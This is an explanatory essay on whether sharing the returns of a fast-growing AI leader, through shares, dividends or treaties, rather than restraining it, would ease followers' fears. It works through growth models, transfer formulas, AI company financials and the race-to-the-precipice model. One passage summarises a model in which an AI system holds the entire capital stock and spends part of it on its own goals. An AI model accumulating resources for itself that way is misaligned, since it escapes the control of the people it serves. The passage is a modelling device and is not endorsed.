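# Sharing the returns of a fast-growing AI power instead of restraining it

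## The growth gap and the proposal to share its returns

Artificial intelligence may let one company, country or group of countries (the leader) raise its output or technical capability much faster than everyone else (the followers). The followers may then fear that the leader will become strong enough to dictate terms to them. Some writers propose slowing the leader down. Others propose letting it grow and giving the followers part of the proceeds, through pledges of company profits, shares that anyone can buy, AI projects that several governments own together, or treaties. Much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work, because growth rates could diverge widely once AGI exists.

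### What a lasting difference in growth does

Suppose two economies each produce 100 units a year. The leader grows at 30% a year and the follower at 3%, so the growth gap, the difference between their yearly rates, is 27 percentage points.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 371 | 116 | 3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 134 | 10 to 1 |
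| 20 | 19,005 | 181 | 105 to 1 |

After t years the ratio is (1.30/1.03)^t, which doubles about every three years. By year 20 the follower produces 81% more than it did at the start, and its citizens may be quite content. But 1% of the leader's output (190 units) now exceeds everything the follower makes, so if the leader spent that 1% on arms, the follower could not match it even by giving up all other activity. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, works out a similar case for investment. A 100-fold gap after twenty years requires a growth difference of about 26 percentage points. If both sides then put a tenth of their output into AI hardware, the leader spends in one year what the follower's economy produces in ten.

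A gap of this size is far outside present experience, and most economists do not forecast one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), published by the White House Council of Economic Advisers in January 2026, compares nine estimates of AI's effect on GDP. Eight of them concern the level of output, mostly about ten years out, and range from roughly 1% to 45% above what it would be without AI. Even a 45% gain over a decade adds less than four points a year to growth. The ninth, made by Robin Hanson in 2001, is a growth rate of 45% a year if AI can do all human tasks, so that capital replaces labour outright. The example above therefore applies to a world with something like AGI. If AI remains a good tool for human workers, the table is much less likely to come true.

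### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI would make economic growth keep accelerating. Today an economy can turn its output into more machines but not into more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could also buy labour, which would produce more output, which could buy more labour. He models this as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is then k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose one country starts with an output of 60, initially growing 3% a year, and another starts with 40, initially growing 2%. After 30 years, their outputs are 600 and 100. Shortly afterwards, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output. Physical limits would prevent that, but by then the larger economy would already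 account for nearly all output.

Davidson acknowledges that the argument depends on several conditions. Countries trade, so the unit that grows is the trading bloc. A leader with a quarter of world output, the present American share, would fall behind the rest of the world if the other countries traded among themselves, so the leader or its bloc must begin with more than half. He finds this plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would put the United States at about 70%. Together with its allies, it is already above half. The leader must also be willing to lose some output. No country can make advanced chips alone, and in his illustration a sudden break in trade temporarily cuts everyone's output to a third, though a gradual separation would reduce it less.

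Davidson's largest doubt is about technology spreading. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century, and stopping them would mean blocking sales that the leader's own companies badly want to make. He expects American AI to end up instructing German workers in German factories, because much of the useful physical capital is there, and the new robots would then be in Germany. He concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. A bloc might make that effort against authoritarian rivals, or a small group might after a coup. He describes the whole piece as speculative and remains unsure whether an American-led bloc could exceed 90% of world output.

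How much copying helps depends on how fast the leader is improving. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower's capability grows each month by its own research plus δ(F − F_B), where F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes. If the leader's research gains one unit a month on the follower's and δ is 5%, the gap stops widening at 20 units, since 5% of 20 is one. If the leader gains four units a month, the gap stops widening at 80, and while the leader keeps accelerating, it never stops widening. The follower's own AI also matters. Engineers who take a product apart at human speed will not keep up with research that runs a hundred times faster, but a follower with nearly equal AI might.

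Sytsma simulated two blocs 4,000 times, varying the assumptions about copying, hardware and investment, to see when leads fade and when they compound. In about a fifth of the runs the blocs converged, and in about half the leader was 100 times richer within twenty years. In 96% of those extreme cases, the technological lead fed its own growth. These shares are not estimates of probability, because he lacked evidence for the assumptions and drew them evenly from deliberately wide ranges, and because he assumed AGI could perfectly substitute for human labour. But they suggest that the size of the danger depends mostly on whether AI speeds up AI research.

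### From output to power

A state with an economic lead must still convert it into the means to coerce others. It can tax its larger economy to buy weapons, factories and research, or put a new civilian technology to military use. OpenAI cites the marine chronometer, which merchants wanted for navigation and which soon let European navies reach coasts that had been safe from them. The conversion might be quicker with AI, since the same systems that run a company's research could design weapons, find vulnerabilities in an enemy's networks or direct robot factories. But *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that a state must first apply AGI to particular tasks at a tolerable cost, and that this will sometimes prove unworkable. The country with the best models also may not gain the most from them. CFR, the American foreign-policy institute, gives equal weight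 to labour markets, public finances and a society's readiness for the change.

A nuclear-armed follower with 1% of the leader's output can still destroy the leader's cities, provided its missiles survive a first strike and get past the leader's defences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the worry that advanced AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. It also reports the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such schemes. The gap therefore matters to a nuclear-armed follower chiefly if it gives the leader a way around the follower's deterrent, but most countries have no nuclear deterrent.

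The gap is dangerous well before year 20 because the follower can see it coming. In the table, the follower's strength relative to the leader is greatest in the first year. If it expects to be at the leader's mercy later, it has a reason to act now, by racing, stealing the technology or attacking. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to preventive war over such fears before, but they see reasons to doubt that this would happen here. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy a rival's programme, and the United States and China are both nuclear powers. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

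### Restrain the leader, or let it grow and share

One answer is restraint. The leader may hold itself back, but *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that this exposes it to a rival that does not. States may instead agree on limits together. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, serves every party better than racing. Or others may try to hold the leader back against its will. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such intervention may come too late. Sytsma took the runs that were heading for a 100-fold gap and limited the leader's chips and hardware once it was five times richer. Medium-strength limits averted the 100-fold gap in 68% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6% of the runs with it.

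The other answer is to change who profits from the growth, which is appealing because nobody has to give the growth up. The philosopher Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies build AGI and sell shares to investors and governments everywhere, including strategic rivals, with perhaps up to 20% for any one country. He hopes that a rival with a stake will feel less hostility and less need to race. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) similarly argues that if the first AGI project might turn into a de facto world government, outsiders have reason to steal the models or bomb the data centres, so the project should give them major benefits and credible assurances that it will not violate their sovereignty. Sharing the returns also narrows the gap in resources, by an amount that depends on the share the leader pays, but a leader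 that has grown strong enough may stop paying.

### Income, use and control

"Sharing AI" can mean three things. A country may receive income, such as a yearly payment or a dividend. It may receive use of the technology, as with the German factory that runs on American AI. Or it may receive control, a say in what the developer builds, whom it serves and whether it stops. Having one does not guarantee the others. The German factory may earn a great deal, particularly if several AI companies compete for its business, and still suddenly lose its supplier if the American government forbids the sale.

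Lawyers and economists draw a similar line in ownership between cash-flow rights (claims to part of an enterprise's income or value) and control rights (powers to make or block decisions). Suppose a woman inherits a fifth of the family bakery in non-voting shares, while her brother holds all the votes. When the bakery pays out 50,000 in dividends, she gets 10,000. But she cannot make it pay dividends, and her brother may spend the profits on new ovens for years. If he uses the profits to buy up the street she lives in, her shares give her no power to block the purchase.

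AI companies already separate the right to vote from the right to profits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has five classes of common stock and that the public can buy one of them. Buyers get one vote per share, but *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that seven people will hold 50.1% of the voting power through a single share of another class. Bostrom's scheme allows for something similar, with illustrative classes that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share. A founder with 1,000 shares of the highest class would have as many votes as the holders of a million ordinary shares, who would collect nearly all the profit. Bostrom would prefer both votes and profits to be spread widely.

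### Who the leader is

It also matters who signs the deal. The leader might be a company, the state where it operates, or a bloc of states, and a promise from one does not bind the others.

A single company outgrowing the world is the least likely case, though Davidson does not rule it out. He imagines a firm with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, against some $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To outgrow the world, the firm would have to double its capital every month for nine months before rivals caught up. He first thought this unlikely, but later judged it more plausible if AI had already sped up AI research by then. The host state, meaning the government with legal and physical power over the place where the work is done, would notice long before the ninth month. *AGI and World Government* predicts that the host would step in, since it has far more force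 than the company and can watch what the company does. A foreign government that owned a fifth of the firm would have a claim against the firm but no promise from the host, which could tax the profits away, nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom therefore wants the host to renounce those powers in advance, in law and treaty if possible.

A deal with only the host, the United States, would not bind the allies it has gathered into Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, the members range from Japan, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, to Qatar, which invests in data centres. Joining the leading bloc would not fully protect a country either. Davidson pictures 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. He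 thinks a common ideology or credible commitments might prevent the second split, but a junior partner would want to know which of these it could rely on.

In most of these arrangements, money is the easiest thing for the leader to share, and a say in what it does with its AI is the hardest. But the follower fears what the leader might do once it is a hundred times stronger, and it is unclear whether a share of the income protects a follower that has no say over the capability.

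## How a share of the returns changes the balance of resources

Suppose the leader pays the follower a fixed fraction of its output every year. Call that fraction the transfer share, s. If Y_L is the leader's output and Y_F the follower's, the leader keeps (1 − s)Y_L and the follower has Y_F + sY_L. The ratio of their resources is then

R = (1 − s)Y_L / (Y_F + sY_L)

or, after dividing top and bottom by Y_L, (1 − s)/(Y_F/Y_L + s). As the leader pulls away, Y_F/Y_L shrinks towards zero and R approaches (1 − s)/s. So the ratio has a ceiling, which depends on the share and not on how fast the leader grows.

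The table applies the formula to the two economies above, growing at 30% and 3% a year. It is only an illustration and does not come from a published model.

| Year | R if s = 5% | R if s = 20% | R if s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 16 | 3.8 | 0.98 |
| Ceiling | 19 | 4 | 1 |

Without payments the ratio would be 105 to 1 by year 20, so even a 5% share makes a large difference. Rearranging the formula gives the share needed for a ceiling of R to 1, which is s = 1/(1 + R). A ceiling of 10 to 1 requires about 9% of the leader's output, and a ceiling of 2 to 1 requires a third.

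The top row shows why a leader might not sign. If it gives the follower 20% from the start, it has 80 units in the first year to the follower's 120, and the leader needs a little over two years to catch up. If it gives 50%, it never catches up. The leader could instead give 20% of what it produces above its original 100 units. It would then give nothing in year 0, and R would be 2.9 after ten years and 3.8 after twenty, so the follower would lose very little from the change.

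The number of followers matters too. If ten equal followers divide a 20% share, each gets 2% while the leader keeps 80%, so the ceiling on the leader's advantage over each follower is 40 to 1. The ceiling is 4 to 1 only if the followers act together.

### Income and capability

The formula treats every unit of income the same, however it is spent. In year 20, with a 20% share, the leader keeps 15,204 units and the follower has 3,982, of which 95% comes from the leader. If the leader put a tenth of what it keeps into AI hardware, it would spend 1,520 units. A follower that did the same would spend 398. But a follower that used the whole transfer for pensions and hospitals, and put a tenth of its own output into hardware, would spend only 18. The leader would then spend 84 times as much on hardware as the follower, even though its income was less than 4 times as large.

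*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models output as the product of physical capital working together with thinking, which either people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the thinking, it can run on whatever hardware exists, so thinking becomes plentiful and the bottleneck becomes machines, which include computing hardware and robots as well as ordinary equipment. A follower with money could therefore gain capability by buying chips and robots, if the leader and its suppliers will sell them.

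The same survey compares two ways of spreading the gains among a population. A government could give everyone an equal, non-transferable stake in the capital, or it could leave the capital with its owners, tax away all the income from it and hand out the money. Incomes come out equal either way, but under the tax a narrow group still holds the capital. Growiec and colleagues suspect that those owners would hide income, move capital abroad and lobby for the payments to grow more slowly than their profits. They are writing about households, but a leading state that pays an annual cheque is in much the same position as those owners. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Trammell concludes that only redistributing capital itself keeps what he calls "real power" widely spread.

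Hardware also wears out. Trammell cites an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate a data centre loses about two-thirds of its value in three years, so a follower that builds its own computing capacity has to keep buying hardware.

### Profits that stay in the company

A treaty could require the leader to pay every year, but a shareholder, like the sister with her fifth of the bakery, may wait years for a dividend. Anthropic, for example, plans no dividends in the near term, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). A section of *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is titled "There Will Be No Dividends".

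Anthropic has little to hand out compared with what it has committed to spend. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and had about $3.45 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. It has signed $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity and cannot cancel contracts worth 70% of that total. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has even less to hand out. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that SpaceX's AI segment lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the company also made $7.72 billion of capital investments in AI.

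A foreign state that owned a fifth of Anthropic would have received about $690 million if the company had paid out all its free cash flow for those six months. At the valuation of $1.8 to $2 trillion that investors expected when the company filed, the stake would be worth $360 to $400 billion. On paper, the state would lose nothing by waiting, because the retained profits should raise the value of its shares. It could also sell a twentieth of the stake each year, which would bring in about $18 to $20 billion at first, but each sale would give up some of the later income that was supposed to hold the ratio down. The share price would also probably fall sharply in a crisis between the two countries, when the follower might most need the cash.

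If the two economies above agreed on a 20% share but the leader paid nothing for the first ten years, the ratio in year 10 would be 10 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1. It would drop to 2.7 to 1 as soon as the payments started. Until then, the follower's part of the profits would go into data centres and models that other people control, so the follower would help pay for any shift in the balance of power during those ten years.

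### Payments as a brake on the leader

The figures so far assume that the leader grows at 30% however much it pays. That is plausible if the money comes out of its citizens' consumption, but if it comes out of investment, the leader grows more slowly. In the extreme case, all the leader's growth comes from reinvesting the year's gains. Paying away 20% of the gains then cuts growth from 30% to 24%, and after twenty years the leader produces 7,386 units instead of 19,005. Its output, before any payment, is 41 times the follower's instead of 105 times. If it pays away half, it grows at 15% and ends with only nine times the follower's output, so sharing on that scale has much of the effect of a deliberate slowdown.

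Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, treat the trade-off as one of harvesting. They imagine an AI system, or a few owners who already consume all they want, holding the entire capital stock and reinvesting nearly everything. A government takes a fraction τ each year for human consumption. Capital then grows according to

K(next year) = (1 − τ) × γA × K(this year)

where A is what a unit of capital yields in a year, counting the surviving capital itself, and γ is the fraction that the AI does not spend on its own goals. A higher τ gives people more now and less later. In the simplest version the best τ equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%.

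The 4% harvest is larger than it sounds because it is taken from everything the AI has, not just its yearly profit. If γA is 1.2, the AI's capital would grow by 20% a year untaxed. A 4% harvest lowers that growth to about 15%, taking nearly a quarter of each year's gain. In a variant where people care more about a steady standard of living, they want more of the money early because they expect to be rich later. The best harvest is then about 11%, which lowers growth to roughly 7%.

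Korinek and Lockwood choose the rate that gives people the best consumption over time, without considering rivalry between countries. A follower that fears the leader would see the leader's slower growth as a benefit, and might ask for more than 4% even if this reduced its own income later. A leader that is also racing a third country would want to pay less.

Payments need not slow the leader if they come out of rents, meaning returns above what investors needed to invest. A company that would have built its data centre for a 10% return and earns 40% has no reason to build less if it must give up some of the extra 30 points. Korinek and Lockwood say governments could in principle tax such rents at close to 100%, though they admit it is hard to tell a rent from a reward for taking a large risk that happened to pay off. But a company that finances its expansion from its own profits will have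 less to spend if it gives those profits away, whether or not they were rents. This matters less for a company that can raise money elsewhere, such as Anthropic, which by Mowshowitz's count has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion.

Growth also depends on how the follower uses the money. If it invests the transfer at the same return, growth shifts from one place to another and world growth need not slow. Trammell thinks such investment would offset only part of the lost growth, because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns than those who would receive the money.

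Owners can also avoid a tax by investing in another country. Suppose investors hold equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax, so they put all new investment into the other. Trammell estimates that the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and after one year if it earns 100%. A leading country that taxed its AI industry heavily to pay followers could therefore lose the industry to a country that shared nothing, unless governments agreed on a common rate. Faster growth would make such an agreement more urgent and, in his view, harder to reach, because a tax haven might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

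### How much of the gain is profit

In the formula, s is a fraction of the leader's total output. Most sharing proposals offer a fraction of company profits, which are much smaller. Suppose the companies in the scheme earn profits equal to 15% of the leader's output. A follower that owns a fifth of these companies has an s of 3%, so its ceiling is 32 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for a fifth of total output. Even if the follower owned the companies outright, the ceiling would be 5.7 to 1.

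A share of an AI company's profits can be a small fraction of its revenue. Anthropic reported operating income of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026, about a tenth of revenue, excluding stock-based pay, changes in the value of its convertible notes and some other non-cash items. A fifth of that income would be about 2% of revenue. In the second quarter, Tully reports, the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion of it on computing. Margins may well widen as the company grows, but a large part of what customers pay goes to the firms that own the chips and data centres. Customers also gain whenever Claude is worth more to them than it costs, and shareholders receive none of that gain. The host state collects its taxes before the company pays any dividend.

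A follower gets some of this without a deal, because its own companies are among the customers and cheap AI services may raise their output considerably. But it cannot count on a stake in the model developers to give it a fixed share of the whole. Trammell points out that most of the gains from railways went to people who shipped goods on them, not to the railways' engineers and owners, though developers of a technology tend to gain more than the average firm. In Growiec and colleagues' model, the share of income going to AI software may surge at first but then tends to zero, while the share going to physical capital tends to 100%. If that is right, a pledge from the model developers covers a shrinking part of the economy, and a follower would do better with a stake in the computing hardware and robots.

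### If nearly all income comes from capital

Most income today is wages. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, has historically been between 20% and 40% in rich countries. Trammell argues that it has stayed there because machines need workers. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. If robots and AI can do all the work, that limit disappears and the capital share rises towards 100%. People and countries would then receive income roughly in proportion to what they own.

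Ownership is far more concentrated than income. Economists measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies Trammell puts it well above 0.9, since the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of household shareholdings and the poorest half own 1%. Ownership of start-ups is even more concentrated, and the proportion of American corporate capital in private firms has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Most citizens cannot invest in such firms directly, but a government with a large investment fund can.

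Poor countries would stop catching up with rich ones. They have been able to grow quickly by importing equipment and putting underused workers to better use, but this stops helping once workers are unnecessary. Trammell expects countries' incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. Oil or minerals would help a few poor countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners often own them, including about half of South Africa's. Foreign ownership in general is a problem for the formula, because Y_F can overstate what the follower can spend. If Americans own the robots in a German factory, the factory's output counts in Germany's GDP but the profit goes to America.

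This depends on AI replacing almost all human work. If some essential tasks still need people, Trammell expects labour to keep a substantial part of income, as do Growiec and colleagues, and people with scarce skills might become very well paid. A follower with a large workforce would then have a solid income of its own, and a modest transfer might be enough.

With full automation, the follower's share of income tends towards its share of the capital. The formula s = 1/(1 + R) then becomes a rule about ownership, and the follower needs a fifth of the capital to stay within 4 to 1. That share may shrink if the follower reinvests less of its returns than the leader. Suppose both sides earn 30% a year on their capital, and the leader reinvests all its returns while the follower spends a third of its own, so the follower's capital grows at 20%. The ratio starts at 4 to 1 and reaches 9 to 1 after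 ten years and 20 to 1 after twenty. To hold it at 4 to 1, the follower would have to receive new capital every year or reinvest as large a part of its returns as the leader does, which would leave little to spend on its citizens in those years.

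## How a financial stake changes the incentives to race or attack

A stake also reduces the follower's net gain from harming the leader. Suppose the leader is a company worth 1,000 and the follower owns 10% of it. Sabotage that halved the company's value would cut the value of the follower's shares from 100 to 50. The follower would go ahead only if it expected a security gain worth more than 50 plus the cost of the operation. Without the shares, the security gain would only have to exceed the cost of the operation.

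The follower's loss grows with the company's value, so the same sabotage would cost it 500 if the company were worth 10,000. But the follower would probably also be more afraid of a company worth that much, and if its fear grows faster than the share price, the stake deters it less. The stake also deters an attack only while the follower holds it. A government planning an attack could sell its shares first, although such a large sale might reveal the plan. If the host state would confiscate an attacker's shares, the follower risks losing the full 100 and has more reason to hold back. But the shares won't deter a follower that expects to lose them in a crisis whatever it does.

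A 10% stake in the leader gives the follower a fairly good reason not to sabotage it, but only a weak reason not to steal from it. Suppose the follower steals the leader's models, earns 50 from them and costs the leader 50 in lost business. The follower's shares in the leader lose 5 in value, so it still gains 45. Ordinary competition works the same way: if the follower's own AI company takes 50 of profit from the leader, the follower is 45 better off.

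### The leader's incentives

The leader owns nothing of the follower in this example, so its motives have not changed. Antitrust economists have studied the same asymmetry between competing firms. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) distinguishes an owner's financial interest from its corporate control, which are other names for cash-flow rights and control rights. If an airline buys a non-voting 10% stake in a rival and then raises its fares, some of its passengers move to the rival, and the airline receives 10% of the profit they bring. It therefore has less reason to keep fares low. The rival receives none of the airline's profits, so it competes as hard as it did before.

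Write V_L for the value of the leader, V_F for the value of the follower's own economy, and a for the fraction of the leader that the follower owns. The follower then wants to maximise

V_F + aV_L

while the leader still wants to maximise V_L alone. If some action would earn the leader 1 and cost the follower 100, the leader will take it. The follower gets back a tenth of the 1 through its shares.

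If the leader owns a fraction b of the follower, it maximises V_L + bV_F. It will refuse any action that earns it less than b times the harm to the follower. If b is 10%, it will no longer do 100 of harm to gain 9. But it will still seize 100 from the follower if it can, because it loses only 10 on its shares, for a net gain of 90. An exchange of shares therefore protects the follower much better from careless or wasteful harm than from theft.

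Voting rights would change this. An owner that controls a rival but has only a small financial stake in it can run the rival to benefit its own business, because the other shareholders bear most of the loss. A follower with a tenth of the profits and a majority of the votes could order the leader to slow down and would bear only a tenth of the lost profits. A frightened follower would find such votes extremely valuable, and the other owners would have good reason not to grant them.

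Shareholders could arguably influence the leader without a majority. Bostrom expects an AGI company to pay more attention than most to what its shareholders want besides profit, because its products could affect their lives so deeply. If millions of them live in follower countries, the managers might avoid hurting those countries. Economists debate a similar claim about common ownership, that managers may compete less hard when the same investors hold shares in several competing firms. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, considers it unsettled how ownership turns into control, and finds the empirical work poorly connected to theory. So a follower would be relying on an effect that economists still dispute among ordinary companies, and even sympathetic managers would not command the host state's army.

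### What a stake does to a race

Racing can hurt everyone even if nobody attacks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level p between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus p, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability p and causes a disaster with probability 1 − p.

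A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth pe more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains εpe/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

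p = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Lower enmity makes the teams more careful because overtaking a rival is worth less to them. Armstrong and his co-authors find that lower enmity also reduces the risk if each team knows its own capability, or if all of them know everyone's.

A share in a rival's success can lower enmity. Suppose two teams care only about money, and each promises the other a fraction a of its winnings. Winning is then worth 1 − a, and losing to a successful rival is worth a. After rescaling so that a team's own success is again worth 1, enmity is (1 − 2a)/(1 − a). The table below uses this value in the model's formulas for two teams, with μ set at 1. The stakes are illustrative and not part of the original model.

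| Share each promises the other | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| One third | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Half | 0 | 0% | 33% | 0% |

A 10% share makes little difference in any column. That fits Bostrom's modest claim that shareholding may reduce the willingness to race "on the margin". A one-third share removes the risk in one column but leaves it above 40% in the other two. If each team knows only its own capability, some risk remains even when the teams split everything equally, because a team that plays safe may lose to a weaker rival that takes bigger chances.

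The result also depends on how much speed a team can gain by being reckless. If μ is 0.1 instead of 1, differences in ability are small and cutting corners usually decides the race. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk is then 95% without sharing and 90% if each side promises to share a third. More competitors also raise the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, five teams run a 60% risk in the version where two teams ran none, so an agreement between two countries may not calm a race that three others have joined.

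The model gives all teams the same enmity, so it cannot represent a follower that owns part of a leader which owns nothing in return. It also excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, although a government that expects to be conquered might feel that way. Teams in the model cannot steal from or bomb each other.

The model's largest omission is what the winner does after the race. The game ends once the AI works, so a loser's payoff of 1 − e, where e is enmity, has to cover everything that happens to it from then on. Suppose the winner pays dividends for ten years and then uses its AI to dictate terms. A loser that foresaw this would have an enmity close to 1, whatever its shares entitled it to. Doubt about payment also raises enmity. If both sides see only an even chance that the winner will pay, a promise of a third is worth a sixth to them. Enmity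 is then 0.8, and the risk in the version without any knowledge of capabilities is 38% instead of zero. A pledge by AI companies to give away extreme profits would be discounted in the same way.

### Would abundance make sharing easy?

There may be so much to share that fighting over it makes little sense. The technologist Eric Drexler argues for this in his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). "Paretotopian" refers to a Pareto improvement, the economist's term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler asks what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. He thinks cooperation would then be the safer way for everyone to end up better off.

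A made-up example shows how a financial stake can reduce the incentive to attack. Two powers have 1 unit each, and AI raises the total to 2,000. If they split it equally, each has 1,000. If they fight, the winner has 1,999 and the loser has 1. A power that values every extra unit equally will fight if it has better than even odds of winning. But most people care less about the second thousand than the first. If a power values each tenfold increase equally, the equal split gives it three such increases, victory gives it about 3.3, and defeat gives it none, so it should fight only if its chance of winning is above about 91%.

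The argument is strongest for wants that a finite amount of resources can satisfy. Bostrom has distinguished these satiable wants from wants that no finite amount can satisfy. Food, housing and medical care are mostly satiable, and a leader with 2,000 units could provide them for every follower while giving up little, so even a rather selfish leader might agree to do it.

Other wants are positional: they depend on how much one has compared with others. Two governments that want to be the world's leading power cannot both succeed, however rich they become. Military safety is largely positional too. If the two powers divided the 2,000 units into 1,900 and 100, the follower would be a hundred times richer than before, but it would have gone from equality to a disadvantage of 19 to 1. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI advances could rupture the balance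 of power and make conflict between great powers more likely. Raising both sides' incomes by the same proportion does not change that balance.

However, a follower's safety depends only partly on how its power compares with the leader's. A nuclear-armed follower needs a working deterrent, but it doesn't need to match the leader's missile count. If AI also makes defence cheap, a follower might buy all the protection it needs with a modest share of the returns. But how much it needs depends on the leader's technology. If the leader finds a way around the deterrent, more money helps the follower only if it can buy a countermeasure in time.

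Abundance is also likely to make a stake a weaker deterrent. The 50 that a follower loses by sabotaging the leader matters a great deal if the follower is poor, but very little if it already has all the income it can use. Its fear of domination, meanwhile, might be as strong as ever. Dividends could still restrain a rich follower if its government wants the money for something with no natural limit, such as an AI programme of its own.

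### Evidence from voters

Some experimental evidence suggests that owning financial assets changes people's politics in a conflict. About six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly assigned 309 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to a control group and offered the other 1,036 either shares or vouchers to buy shares. Most of the shares tracked companies or indices from Israel or the Palestinian Authority, and each portfolio was initially worth about $50 or $100. Each week for up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holdings, and they forfeited that tenth if they entered no decision.

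The researchers sent the political questions in separate, anonymous surveys, so that participants would not give the answers they thought a peace researcher wanted. This seems to have worked. When asked what the study could teach researchers, only one participant mentioned the elections.

Among people offered assets, 30.9% voted for parties of the left, which favoured restarting peace talks, compared with 24.8% of the control group. The vote for the right, which was sceptical of talks, was 31.2% among those offered assets and 35.8% in the control group. These figures include the roughly one-fifth of people offered assets who never took part in the trading. The shift to the left remains after controlling for earlier votes, income, religion and many other factors. The fall in the right's vote is about the same size with those controls, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

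This is a large effect for $50, but it does not seem to come from the money at stake. About a third of the participants with assets had to cash out before the election, so they could no longer profit from a peaceful result, yet their votes shifted at least as much as the others'. A $50 portfolio also had almost as large an effect as a $100 one. Jha and Shayo think that following the market made people more aware of what the conflict was costing the whole economy. Participants became more willing to accept specific concessions, and signs of the effect on voting intentions remained a year later.

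In the sabotage example, by contrast, the follower holds back to protect its shares. If governments responded like these voters, a small stake might work about as well as a large one, which would make sharing cheap. But a finance ministry already knows what a war would cost, so a government probably has less to learn from owning shares than a first-time investor does.

On the other hand, the experiment may understate the effect of money on governments, which could have a financial motive even if voters do not. A voter with $100 of shares has almost no influence on their price, so has little reason to vote with them in mind. A government that owns a tenth of an AI company can be fairly sure that its decision whether to bomb the company's data centres will affect the share price.

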